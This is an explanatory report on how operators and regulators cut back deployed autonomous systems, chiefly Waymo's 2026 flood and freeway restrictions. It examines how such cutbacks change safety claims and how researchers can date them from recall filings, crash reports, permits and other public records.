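# Scope reductions in deployed autonomous systems and what they show about safety claims

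## How a deployed system is cut back, and what a safety claim covers

Robotaxis, driverless trucks, warehouse robots and software agents (AI products that act through tools, accounts or other software) all go into service with limits on what they may do. Operators usually loosen those limits as they gain experience, but sometimes they tighten them. A taxi company may take its cars off the freeway or put a person back in the front seat, and a warehouse may go back to human pickers. A scope reduction, or cutback, is a change after launch that narrows where, when or how a system acts, or that adds human supervision. Most operators have already told the public that the system is safe by the time they cut it back, and it is often unclear how much of that assurance still holds.

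On 20 April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody aboard came to a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, slowed down and drove in. The water carried it into Salado Creek (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*). That same day, Waymo barred its cars from higher-speed roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. It described the restriction to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in a form dated 6 May (NHTSA, 2026, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*). Anyone who assessed Waymo's cars on 1 May was therefore assessing a service whose limits had changed eleven days earlier, and no public federal record yet showed the change.

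### The system, its limits and the people around it

A robotaxi's automated driving system, or ADS, is the part that drives. ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, gives the industry's definition: the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The driving task consists of steering, braking, watching the road and responding to what appears on it, but not choosing the destination. A car that keeps its lane while a human driver watches the road has driver assistance, not an ADS.

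An automated driving system has an operational design domain, the set of conditions its makers designed it for. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, includes geography, road type, speed range, weather and time of day among those conditions in a December 2025 draft of its testing rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. Waymo instead uses the term "approved scope of operation" in its recall filings. The two ideas are similar, but a company can narrow its approved scope in an afternoon without redesigning anything. In April, Waymo narrowed its scope with weather controls and changes to the cars' maps.

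"Driverless" rarely means that no human is involved. A safety monitor sits in or near the vehicle, watches the system and can intervene. Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, calls the person aboard its trucks an observer and says that this person does not operate them. Other people work remotely. The British standards body BSI (2023) defines remote assistance as information or advice from beyond line of sight, and excludes from it both driving and any immediate safety-critical intervention. A remote assistant might tell a stopped car which side of a parked lorry to pass, but the ADS still drives the car past it. A remote driver, by contrast, steers and brakes in real time.

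From here on, a safety claim means a statement that a named system, in named conditions and with named supervision, is safe to a stated standard. The claim rests on a safety case, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Regulators now ask for safety cases. California made one a condition of permits in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, also built around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous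 vehicles* (2026).

Under the California draft, a manufacturer's safety case should describe the expected fleet size, the operational design domain and the arrangements for remote assistance, including the average and maximum delay on the link between the car and the remote assistant. An operator that changes any of these changes something its safety argument depends on.

### Five parts of a safety claim

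Nearly every safety claim about a deployed system has five parts, whether or not the company spells them out: the version of the system, the operating conditions, the supervision, the outcome someone measured, and the standard of comparison. An invented claim has all five:

> Version 4 of our driving system has 80 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than the city's human drivers when it drives on city streets in dry weather, with only passengers in the car and remote assistants on call.

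Suppose the evidence is 4 injury crashes in 10 million miles, when the city's human drivers would have had 20 over the same distance. Those 10 million miles are the exposure, meaning the miles, trips or tasks over which someone counts incidents.

Now the company installs version 5, which drives 500,000 miles without an injury crash. This is weak evidence of its safety. Human drivers in this city would average one injury crash over that distance. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, a system with the same crash rate would still drive 500,000 miles without one about 37 percent of the time. The 80 percent figure is for version 4. Version 5 may well be better, but showing that would take an argument about how similar the two versions are, or many more miles.

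Removing "in dry weather" from the safety claim extends it to driving in rain. None of the 10 million miles were driven in rain, so they provide no evidence for that part of the claim.

Supervision can make a system look safer than it is. If a safety monitor in the front seat had prevented six injury crashes over the same distance, the record would still show 4 against a baseline of 20. Without the monitor there would have been 10, a 50 percent reduction, so the original record measures the safety of the car and the monitor together.

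The choice of outcome matters as much. A count of injury crashes leaves out the times a car blocks a fire engine or enters a closed lane, unless somebody gets hurt. The choice of comparison group can also change the headline figure, even if the cars behave the same. Sober drivers in new cars with automatic emergency braking might have 5 injury crashes over the 10 million miles, and the same system has 20 percent fewer than that.

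Real claims tend to leave parts out. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports Waymo's claim of 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human-driven vehicles, and 82 percent fewer injury-causing ones, across its rider-only miles. The claim gives the outcomes and the comparison. It also partly describes the supervision, since "rider-only" means that nobody sat behind the wheel but does not rule out remote assistance. The short form of the claim doesn't specify software versions or roads, so it pools all those included in the miles. That matters for the incidents behind California's freeway ban in November 2026. Waymo said that its cars' entry into a construction closure on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. If so, the incident adds nothing to the count of serious crashes, and the 95 percent figure could be accurate even if the cars had a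 real problem with construction zones.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe from claims that it is safe only under certain constraints, and from claims that it is safe because its designers restricted its abilities. A cutback often moves a claim from the first class into one of the others. Before 20 April, one could say that Waymo's cars drove safely on the higher-speed roads in their area, but after that date the claim had to exclude roads that might flood.

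### Kinds of cutback

The five parts also give a way to classify cutbacks, by asking which part of the claim each one changes.

| Kind of cutback | What the operator does | What changes in the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions removed | Closes certain roads, hours, speeds or weather to the system | Operating conditions |
| Human added or moved | Puts a monitor in the vehicle, or moves that person to a following car or a remote desk | Supervision |
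| Feature withdrawn | Switches off something the system could do, such as a software agent's power to make payments | System version |
| Fleet or site closed | Runs fewer vehicles, or leaves a city or warehouse | Operating conditions, if a place drops out; exposure also grows more slowly or stops |
| Wording changed | Restates the claim in narrower terms | Any part, most often the outcome or the comparison |

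Moving a human monitor fits less easily in the table than the other entries. A monitor who moves from the front seat to a car behind is still supervising, but with a worse view and no brake pedal. The company may present the move as progress towards driverless service, and it may be. The table includes it because it changes the supervision that the safety claim covers, and because an outsider who looks only at the empty seat will not know that the monitor is now in another car.

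A change in the wording of a safety claim can be the first visible sign of a scope reduction, though it is not strictly one itself, since every vehicle can keep operating as before. A company that used to write "safer than a human driver" and now writes "fewer serious-injury crashes on city streets" has narrowed its claim, and the reader should ask whether it has narrowed the service in the same way.

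One event can fall into several rows. When Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways in November 2026, it said it would keep testing there with a "trained autonomous specialist" in the car, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Safety claims about the public service therefore no longer cover freeways, and claims about freeway testing again cover a car with a human specialist in it.

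Some safety fixes don't reduce a system's scope. A recall is the formal US remedy for a defect, and for an ADS it can mean new software or a narrower scope. Waymo's December 2025 recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covered cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. The remedy was a software update, which created a new version and with it a new safety claim, but did not remove any roads from the area where the cars could drive. The flood recall began with a cutback, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the form.

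### Paused or withdrawn, chosen or ordered

Unlike a permanent withdrawal, a pause comes with some prospect of return. Companies have an incentive to call a withdrawal a pause, so the label is weak evidence that service will return unless the company also states a condition for ending the pause. Waymo stated one in May 2026, when its cars had been entering freeway construction zones. Its recall report to NHTSA (2026) describes freeway restrictions that would last until the company had identified and addressed the root causes. By 30 July, Waymo had updated the software and its cars were days away from returning to Bay Area freeways, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026).

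That was a genuine pause, and it ended as promised, but the problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars drove into the closure on Route 101. A return to service is evidence that the operator thinks it has fixed the fault, but only later driving can show whether it has.

The DMV then ordered Waymo's driverless cars off California freeways by changing the company's permit on 11 November. Potter reports that before lifting the restriction, the agency wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. There is no date for the cars' return. The agency's April rules allow it to limit an operator's fleet size, locations, speeds or the weather it operates in without shutting down the whole service.

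California's authority stops at the state line, yet Waymo also took its cars off the freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* calls the nationwide suspension voluntary, which is legally correct. But the suspension is weak evidence of independent caution, because a California regulator had just found the same operations to be an "imminent hazard". Knowing whether a cutback was chosen or ordered lets outsiders identify who made the decision, but they need the dates to judge how much pressure lay behind a chosen one.

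### Three explanations

Why did the operator, or the regulator, do it? The cases in the following sections turn on three answers.

Safety explains a scope reduction when the operator or a regulator found a hazard, even if the hazard has hurt no one and the system is no worse than a human driver overall. The DMV's draft rules define an imminent hazard as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue unrestricted while the agency investigates. Because the definition concerns future injury, an agency can meet the standard before anyone has been hurt.

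Liability explains a cutback when someone wants to reduce their legal or contractual risk. In California, for example, the DMV requires manufacturers to show that they can pay court judgments for injury, death and property damage through insurance, a surety bond or self-insurance. The draft testing rules set the amount at $5 million. A truck manufacturer, an insurer or a warehouse owner can also insist that a human be present, even if the operator sees no need for one.

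Economics explains a cutback when the service costs more than it earns, for example when a robot works exactly as its maker promised but loses money on every order.

Several reasons can apply to the same cutback. For example, a robotaxi company might stop running after midnight when its cameras do poorly at a few unlit junctions, its insurer wants a higher premium for those hours, and it has only eleven passengers a night. It is more useful to ask whether the company would have made the cutback without each reason than to ask for the real reason, which may not have an answer. If the company would have kept running with better cameras, the hazard was decisive. If it would have ended the service anyway because it had so few passengers, the cutback is very weak evidence about the cameras, although they still do poorly at those junctions. If each reason would have been enough on its own, there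 is no single real reason.

### How quiet is quiet?

"Quiet" is more useful as a description of how openly a cutback was disclosed than as a word for "sneaky", which is how people often use it. The quietest cutbacks are unannounced, and outsiders discover them for themselves, perhaps when the app starts offering longer routes. Less quiet cutbacks are announced late, and the least quiet are announced promptly but without a reason.

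Late announcements can be measured by the disclosure lag, the time between a cutback taking effect and the public being able to learn of it. California's freeway order took effect on 11 November and the DMV announced it on 17 November, a lag of six days. In this case the regulator was as late as the company. For the flood restriction, the lag depends on which date counts as disclosure. Electrek (2026) reports that Waymo filed the recall on 30 April, NHTSA gives the report date as 1 May, and the form is dated 6 May, but the public may not have been able to read anything on those dates. In a letter of 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo that it was making the details public (NHTSA, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026), which puts the lag at about 21 days.

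Stated reasons also vary in how much they explain. Waymo told Paoletto that it had restricted freeway driving outside California to "evaluate our performance", which explains little, though anyone who had read about the California order could infer the rest.

An unannounced reduction is, by itself, poor evidence of bad faith. An operator that adjusts its maps for every storm cannot issue a press release each time, and riders would soon stop reading them. The delay before the public learns of a reduction matters because people meanwhile keep applying the old safety claim to a system that no longer runs under the old conditions.

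## Finding the change in public records

A researcher can start with the safety claim that a cutback might affect, recording its exact words, the date and the page where the company published them. It helps to save a copy of the page, since companies rewrite their websites. The researcher can then record the claim's five parts: software version, operating conditions, supervision, outcome and comparison. Any part the company didn't specify is best left blank, because a wrong guess about the supervision in March will look like a change when the real arrangement becomes public in June.

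The next step is to list the records that should change if the system did. If a company stops running robotaxis on freeways, the change may appear in a federal recall report, a state permit, a help page and the routes that the app offers. If it puts a person back in the front seat, the change may appear only in job advertisements and riders' videos. Making the list first helps later, when some of the records show nothing. An unchanged permit is decent evidence that the regulator hasn't ordered a change, but it doesn't show whether the company made one voluntarily, because a company can always do less than its permit allows.

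Comparing two copies of the same record, one from before the suspected change and one from after it, can show whether the system's scope was reduced. A help page that lists four cities in June is evidence of a withdrawal only if an earlier copy listed five.

The last step is to date both the cutback and its disclosure. Often the cutback can only be dated to a range. Suppose an archived page offers freeway rides on 3 March and a copy from 28 March does not. The company changed the wording within those 25 days, but the cars may have left the freeway earlier or later. Giving the range is better than picking a day in the middle.

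### The recall report

Vehicles have the best public record of any autonomous system because US law requires manufacturers to report safety defects. The federal recall regulation, NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), requires a manufacturer to file a report within five working days after it or the agency determines that a defect is related to safety. These filings are called Part 573 reports, after the regulation's place in the federal code.

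The five days run from the decision that a safety defect exists, not from the first incident or the cutback. A company can therefore take its cars off a road and spend three weeks deciding whether the fault is a safety defect without missing the deadline. Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May 2026, and its Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), dates Waymo's report to 12 June, four working days after the decision. NHTSA wrote the letter, which gave notice that the details were becoming public, on 17 June. Although Waymo met the deadline, the federal record came out 29 days after the cutback.

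A first report only has to name the manufacturer, identify the vehicles, and describe the defect and its risk. The manufacturer has five working days to send the rest after confirming it, and the same time to amend the vehicle details or the remedy after learning something new.

Four parts of the form are most useful for finding a cutback. One identifies the recalled vehicles and explains how they differ from similar ones outside the recall. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the form for the freeway recall, Waymo lists 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems and explains that the systems outside the recall cannot drive on freeways without a human driver. The form therefore gives a dated count of the systems that could drive on freeways without a human driver, which is hard to find elsewhere.

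The defect field describes the fault and its risk. Waymo wrote that its cars might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, because they gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. Those are different faults and need different fixes. The form has a separate field for the cause, which Waymo left blank.

The chronology must cover the principal events behind the decision, including field reports and the dates when the manufacturer received them. It often mentions interim measures that the company announced nowhere else. Waymo's chronology includes an earlier set of freeway restrictions, which came out of meetings that began on 20 April, so 19 May may be up to a month too late as the date of the first freeway cutback. But the company writes the chronology and chooses which events count as principal.

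The remedy field in a recall record may describe a repair to the system or only a restriction on where it drives, so it is useful to check which. In the flood recall, the only remedy at first was the cutback. NHTSA accepted it as an interim measure and told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. At that stage, Waymo was keeping its cars away from places where they might meet deep water, but the cars had not become any better at recognising it.

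### Comparing two versions of the same report

Manufacturers amend these reports, and the account can change considerably between versions. Waymo sent NHTSA one version of the freeway report on 17 June and another on 2 July.

| Field | 17 June | 2 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remedy | Software improvements and new operating procedures, still to come | Software updates from 16 June; freeway driving began to resume on 25 June |
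| Effect of the remedy | Better performance in and around freeway construction zones | Better recognition of the zones, lower speed when the car may be in one, better response to emergency vehicles, more remote assistance |
| Correction in production vehicles | They use the latest scope of operation | They receive the latest software release |
| Completion | Waymo will update the filing | All vehicles capable of driverless operation had the software by 29 June |
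| Cause | Blank | Blank |
| Chronology | Ends with the decision of 8 June | No change |

In the third row, the remedy changes from limiting where the cars go to changing how they drive. A reader who saw only the June version would conclude that the cutback was still the remedy. With only the July version, they might miss that the cutback had ever been the remedy, unless they also read the chronology.

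The July version also mentions more remote assistance for a car that has entered a construction zone. A claim about freeway driving after 25 June therefore covers both new software and more human help. If the cars then did better, the record could not show how much of the improvement came from the software.

The phrase "began to resume" in the recall report also needs careful reading. On 30 July, five weeks after the date given there, Barmann reported that Waymo's cars were still days away from returning to Bay Area freeways. Both statements can be true if Waymo started somewhere else or without passengers. The recall report covers the whole fleet, so a local cutback can continue after the date in the report.

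Each version is worth saving under its own submission date. The date on the form is that version's date, while the acknowledgement letter gives the date of the manufacturer's report. This is probably why the flood form is dated 6 May and NHTSA's letter about it refers to a report of 1 May.

### After the recall, and before it

A completed recall means only that the vehicles have the remedy. NHTSA can later open a recall query to examine whether the remedy works. It opened one into Waymo's school-bus recall on 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026), a page in a third-party registry. Waymo had said the corrective software was on all its cars by 17 November 2025, and NHTSA stated that most of the reported incidents happened after that date.

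Outsiders can also start a record by sending NHTSA a defect petition. One petitioner alleged that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones and supplied three video links. NHTSA received the petition on 23 September 2026 and opened a file on 9 October, according to its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The agency had then agreed only to evaluate the allegation and decide whether to grant the petition.

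An investigation can become public well before any recall, so the investigation file is the first place to look when a company is under investigation. NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, another robotaxi developer, on 6 May 2026 and announced it two days later, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* (2026). The recall reached the agency on 20 August, 106 days after the investigation began.

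### Crash reports

NHTSA also orders named manufacturers and operators to report crashes. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. It covers a crash if the automated system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact until the end of the crash. The company must report within five calendar days of learning of the crash if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, if an airbag deployed, or if a vehicle needed towing. It has until the 15th of the following month to report lesser crashes that probably caused more than $1,000 of damage. It must report crashes below that threshold only if its own vehicle was the only one involved or struck something.

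An event counts as a crash under the order only if it involves a physical impact and at least alleged damage or injury. The data can therefore miss the behaviour that leads to a cutback, such as driving into the Route 101 closure.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. An outsider needs the first two to match a crash to a safety claim about a particular version and set of conditions. The narrative is often the only place to learn what a remote assistant was doing. NHTSA can reject a request, but it withholds the information until its chief counsel has decided.

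NHTSA's public crash file has less detail than the reports companies submit. According to the agency's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page where it publishes the data, the file gives the month of each crash but not the day and leaves out the last six characters of the vehicle identification number. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, so if a company's crashes fall from 40 a month to 20, the file can't show whether its cars became safer or it parked half of them. The file can also contain several reports of one crash, so a count should use NHTSA's identifier for matching incidents.

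A fall in raw crash counts after June 2025 is partly due to a change in NHTSA's reporting rules. The agency's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains which requirements it dropped that month. Before then, companies reported every crash involving an automated driving system, however minor. Several companies would often report the same crash, and a company with nothing to report had to confirm that every month. Now, when a company files nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it had no reportable crashes or failed to report them.

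NHTSA made the change because it found that duplicate reports added little and that its own follow-up often began days after the old one-day deadline for serious crashes. It estimates that the burden on companies fell from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. The change seems reasonable for an agency that looks for defects and can call the company for details, but outsiders can't do that, and they lost a continuous data series.

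### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means operation outside a testing programme. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies hold permits to test with a driver and six have received permits to test without one.

The effect of an order depends on which permit it changes. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that the DMV had restricted Waymo from "operating or testing" its vehicles on freeways, yet Waymo said it was still testing there with specialists behind the wheel. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) resolves the apparent conflict by reporting that the DMV restricted the deployment and driverless-testing permits, which left Waymo able to test with a driver.

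The deployment rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* require a manufacturer to identify its operational design domain and certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving autonomously outside it. To change its operating parameters, the manufacturer must file an updated safety case and test for at least 25,000 more miles, or 250,000 for heavy trucks. An outsider can learn from these filings which conditions the manufacturer has asked to operate in.

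A permit sets only the maximum area a company may serve. On 21 November 2025 the DMV extended Waymo's permitted area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, but Waymo announced no timetable for using it, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Someone who mistook the permit map for a service map would have counted cities Waymo did not yet serve, and might later have reported their absence from the service area as a cutback.

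The freeway order restricted only part of what Waymo's permits allowed, and the company's service on ordinary streets continued. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the agency had found an imminent hazard because Waymo's cars kept entering active construction zones where people were working, even after earlier restrictions and corrective action.

Less serious conduct can also lead to a restriction. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to give a company a notice of noncompliance when its car breaks a traffic law. Repeated or severe cases may bring "incremental enforcement actions", up to suspension or revocation, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. If a car enters an emergency area closed to autonomous vehicles, its operator can face a restriction or a suspension, depending on the circumstances, Automotive Fleet reports.

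A robotaxi company that wants to charge fares also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues its decisions as dated letters. In one letter, the commission approved a Waymo filing with an effective date of 14 August 2026 (CPUC, 2026). A change in the right to carry paying passengers should appear in these letters even if the DMV permit stays the same.

### Warehouses and software agents

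Nobody has to file a recall report when a warehouse removes its robots or a software company restricts what its agent can do, so outsiders have to work from records kept for other purposes.

Injury records are the closest equivalent to crash data for warehouses. Large US warehouses send them for each calendar year to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) by 2 March of the next year, and OSHA publishes them by site. An injury in January can take 14 months to appear. The annual summary includes hours worked, so one can calculate a rate, which NHTSA's crash file does not allow. But the form has no box for robots, so readers can tell that one was involved only if the employer mentioned it in the description.

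Investor filings are better for finding closures. A company listed in the United States must disclose certain major events within four business days, including a decision to close operations at a material cost. It must also file a quarterly report within about six weeks of the quarter's end. "Material" means important to investors, so a large retailer may not have to report closing one robotic warehouse. Mass layoff notices, which many US employers must give 60 days ahead, sometimes reveal a closure before it happens.

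For a software agent, the developer's pages are the main source. A changelog may give the exact day a feature was removed, if the developer listed it. An archived help page can show that an agent used to make payments without the approval it now requires. Terms of service often change for legal reasons while the product stays the same, so a new clause about human approval is weak evidence unless the help page or repeated tests of the agent confirm it.

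Job advertisements are useful for finding staff whom the company doesn't mention. An advertisement for night-shift remote operators is good evidence that the company planned to have some, but not that it hired any or that the role was new, since it may have been replacing operators who left.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a general duty to report incidents. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment and breaches of fundamental-rights law. Under the Act's original timetable the duty applied from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed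 postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Whether a missing report is a breach therefore depends on which date applies to the system.

Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Neither article requires anyone to publish the reports. Because harm triggers both duties, a developer that withdraws a risky feature before anything goes wrong does not have to report the withdrawal under either article. Cars mostly come under the EU's vehicle-approval laws instead.

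### Counts kept by riders

Riders and enthusiasts fill some of these gaps by logging the vehicles they see, as they do with Tesla's robotaxis. One clear, dated photograph can prove that a particular car was on a particular road with nobody in the driver's seat. Estimating a fleet's size from many such sightings is much harder.

Suppose a fleet has 100 cars, each equally likely to be the next one seen. If riders log 200 sightings in a month, they will record about 87 different cars. If they lose interest and log only 100 sightings the next month, they will record about 63. The monthly count falls 27 percent even though the company has not withdrawn any cars. A running total of different cars seen never falls, even if the company scraps half the fleet.

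A better way to estimate fleet size comes from wildlife biology. If riders see 40 cars in one week and 50 in the next, with 20 appearing in both, the estimated fleet is 40 × 50 ÷ 20, or 100. The formula assumes that every car is equally easy to see. In practice, some cars operate in busy districts where these riders live, so the riders see the same cars repeatedly and the estimate is too low.

The formula can also miss a cutback completely. If the company withdraws 40 of its 100 cars at random between the two weeks, about 24 of the 40 cars seen in the first week will still be running. If riders then see 30 cars in the second week, about 12 will be cars they saw in the first. The formula gives 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100, which is the size of the fleet in the first week, although only 60 cars remain.

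Trackers that use official data can't always identify which vehicle crashed. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety records* matches crash reports to the site's own lists of vehicles by the 11 public characters at the start of the vehicle identification number. Its 2,686 matched reports contain only 109 different prefixes, about 25 reports for each. Many cars of the same model share a prefix, so a match shows only that the crashed vehicle could be one on the list.

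### Sources and their delays

The delays below come from the cases and filing deadlines above where those exist. The others are rough estimates.

| Source | What it can prove | Typical delay before the public can see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part 573 report and NHTSA's letter | The company's account of the defect, any interim limits and the remedy | 21 and 29 days after the cutback in Waymo's flood and freeway recalls |
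| NHTSA investigation or petition file | That the agency is examining an alleged fault | Two days after opening for Avride |
| NHTSA crash file | That a company reported a crash with the system on, and in which month | One to three months |
| California DMV permit | What the company may do, and under which permit | Six days for the freeway order |
| CPUC letter | Whether the company may carry paying passengers | Probably days |
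| OSHA injury records | Injuries and hours worked at a site | Two to 14 months, plus OSHA's processing time |
| Investor filings | Closures large enough to matter to investors, and their cost | Four business days to several months |
| Archived help pages and terms of service | That the wording changed between two copies | Days to months, depending on when someone saved a copy |
| Changelogs | That the developer announced a change, and when | Same day, if the developer lists it |
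| Job advertisements | That the company wanted people for a role | None; they can appear before the change |
| EU serious-incident reports | That a provider told the authorities of serious harm | No routine publication |
| Riders' trackers | That someone saw a given vehicle at a given place and time | Hours to days |

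## Is the cause safety? Waymo's freeway and flood restrictions

If a hazard caused a cutback, the cutback's scope and timing should fit the hazard. An operator whose cars mistakenly drive into freeway construction zones should suspend freeway service within days of the incidents and keep operating on city streets. Because its cars run much the same software everywhere, it should also suspend freeway service in cities where nobody has ordered it to. It should restore the service after a technical change, not after a legal settlement or better quarterly results.

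A cutback that fits all four predictions is hard to explain without a hazard, though other causes can produce some of the same results. A company afraid of lawsuits might act just as fast, and one that loses money on freeway trips might drop them in every city at once. But a company losing money has no reason to wait for an incident, and a software update does not make a route profitable.

Waymo's 2026 restrictions make a good test because the company's recall reports give dates for most of the incidents and decisions. The restrictions also include one case that fits the predictions badly.

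### Three freeway restrictions in seven months

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign and into a planned construction zone on a freeway. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee, an internal group that can restrict where the cars drive, began a series of meetings the next day and restricted freeway driving, according to the company's amended recall report to NHTSA. The restriction would last until Waymo had taken steps to improve how its cars detect and respond to freeway closures. The company did not give a start date, an end date or a list of roads.

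On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way, so Waymo had either lifted that restriction by then or never applied it there. According to SFist (2026), a rider who took a trip around that time posted that the car "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops". Waymo did not say whether that car was one of the seven.

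The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until Waymo had found and addressed the root causes. *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the pause covered San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, the only markets with freeway service. On 1 June Waymo's Safety Board, which decides on recalls, asked for more information about how the cars behaved around construction. On 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 driving systems that could use freeways without a human driver.

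Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and finished the update on 29 June, so some cars returned before the whole fleet had been updated. Most riders probably noticed the return much later. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, dated the restart to late July.

The problem recurred in the autumn, and Waymo counted eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). These presumably include the three cars that entered the Route 101 closure on 5 November. On 6 November another car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which police weave slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back. An officer had to swerve in front of the car.

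That same day Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the recall report quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere else.

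Waymo filed the resulting recall on 19 November. It covers 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, and its only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. On 30 November, Rivers said the company was still working on a permanent remedy.

The incident on 5 November came 133 days after freeway driving began to resume, but that figure overstates how durable the repair was. The first of the eight autumn incidents may have come as early as 1 October, day 98. If Bay Area riders regained freeway service only around the start of August, the Route 101 incident came about three months later.

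### When the public could have known

The gap between a cutback and its disclosure varied from two days to about two months.

| Cutback | Took effect | Public could learn of it | Disclosure lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flood restriction | 20 April | 11 May, NHTSA's letter | 21 days |
| First freeway restriction | 20 April at the earliest | 17 June, Waymo's recall report | Up to 58 days |
| Second freeway restriction | 19 May | 21 May, Waymo's statement to the press | 2 days (29 to the federal record) |
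| California's freeway order | 11 November | 17 November, DMV announcement | 6 days |
| Waymo's pause in other states | 11 November | 17 November, Waymo's statement to the press | 6 days |

The 6 November update may also belong in the table. "Reduce exposure" suggests that Waymo kept its cars away from places with closed lanes, which would be a cutback, but the phrase could also describe a change in how the cars drive. If it was a cutback, the public did not learn of it for at least 13 days, because Waymo did not file the recall until 19 November.

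Waymo was quickest to disclose the restriction that customers were most likely to notice. The May pause began just before a holiday weekend and, as SFist pointed out, stopped freeway rides to San Francisco's airport. The April restriction drew much less attention. On 18 June, two months after most of the Phoenix incidents happened, CBS News covered them in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

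Some reports misdate the November pause. Hogan, writing on Saturday 21 November, placed it on "Wednesday", which a reader would take to mean 18 November. But ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) had already reported the pause on 17 November, citing a Waymo spokesperson who told the Associated Press that it began on Wednesday 11 November. Hogan may have mixed up the two Wednesdays.

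Waymo stopped driving on freeways in Arizona, Florida and Texas on the same day as California's order, so the dates alone can't show which came first. If it had stopped on 18 November instead, it would have kept driving for seven days after the order and stopped a day after the headlines, which would look like a response to bad press.

### How well the predictions hold

The restrictions match the hazards fairly well. After the freeway incidents, Waymo stopped driving on freeways but continued on city streets, and after the San Antonio flood it stopped using higher-speed roads where and when flooding was likely. The freeway restrictions were broader than the hazard, since most stretches of freeway have no construction on most days. But a car can't follow a rule to avoid construction zones if it can't reliably recognise them, so avoiding freeways altogether was probably the narrowest restriction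 Waymo could trust.

The timing fits a safety explanation in spring but not in autumn. Waymo cut back service on the day of the San Antonio flood, and a day after the seven Bay Area incidents. In April its committee met nine days after the first Phoenix incident and one day after the other five. In autumn Waymo first made a smaller change, on 6 November, and moved to a full pause only after three more incidents, on the day of a state order. The pause came six days after the Route 101 closure and up to 41 days after the first autumn incident.

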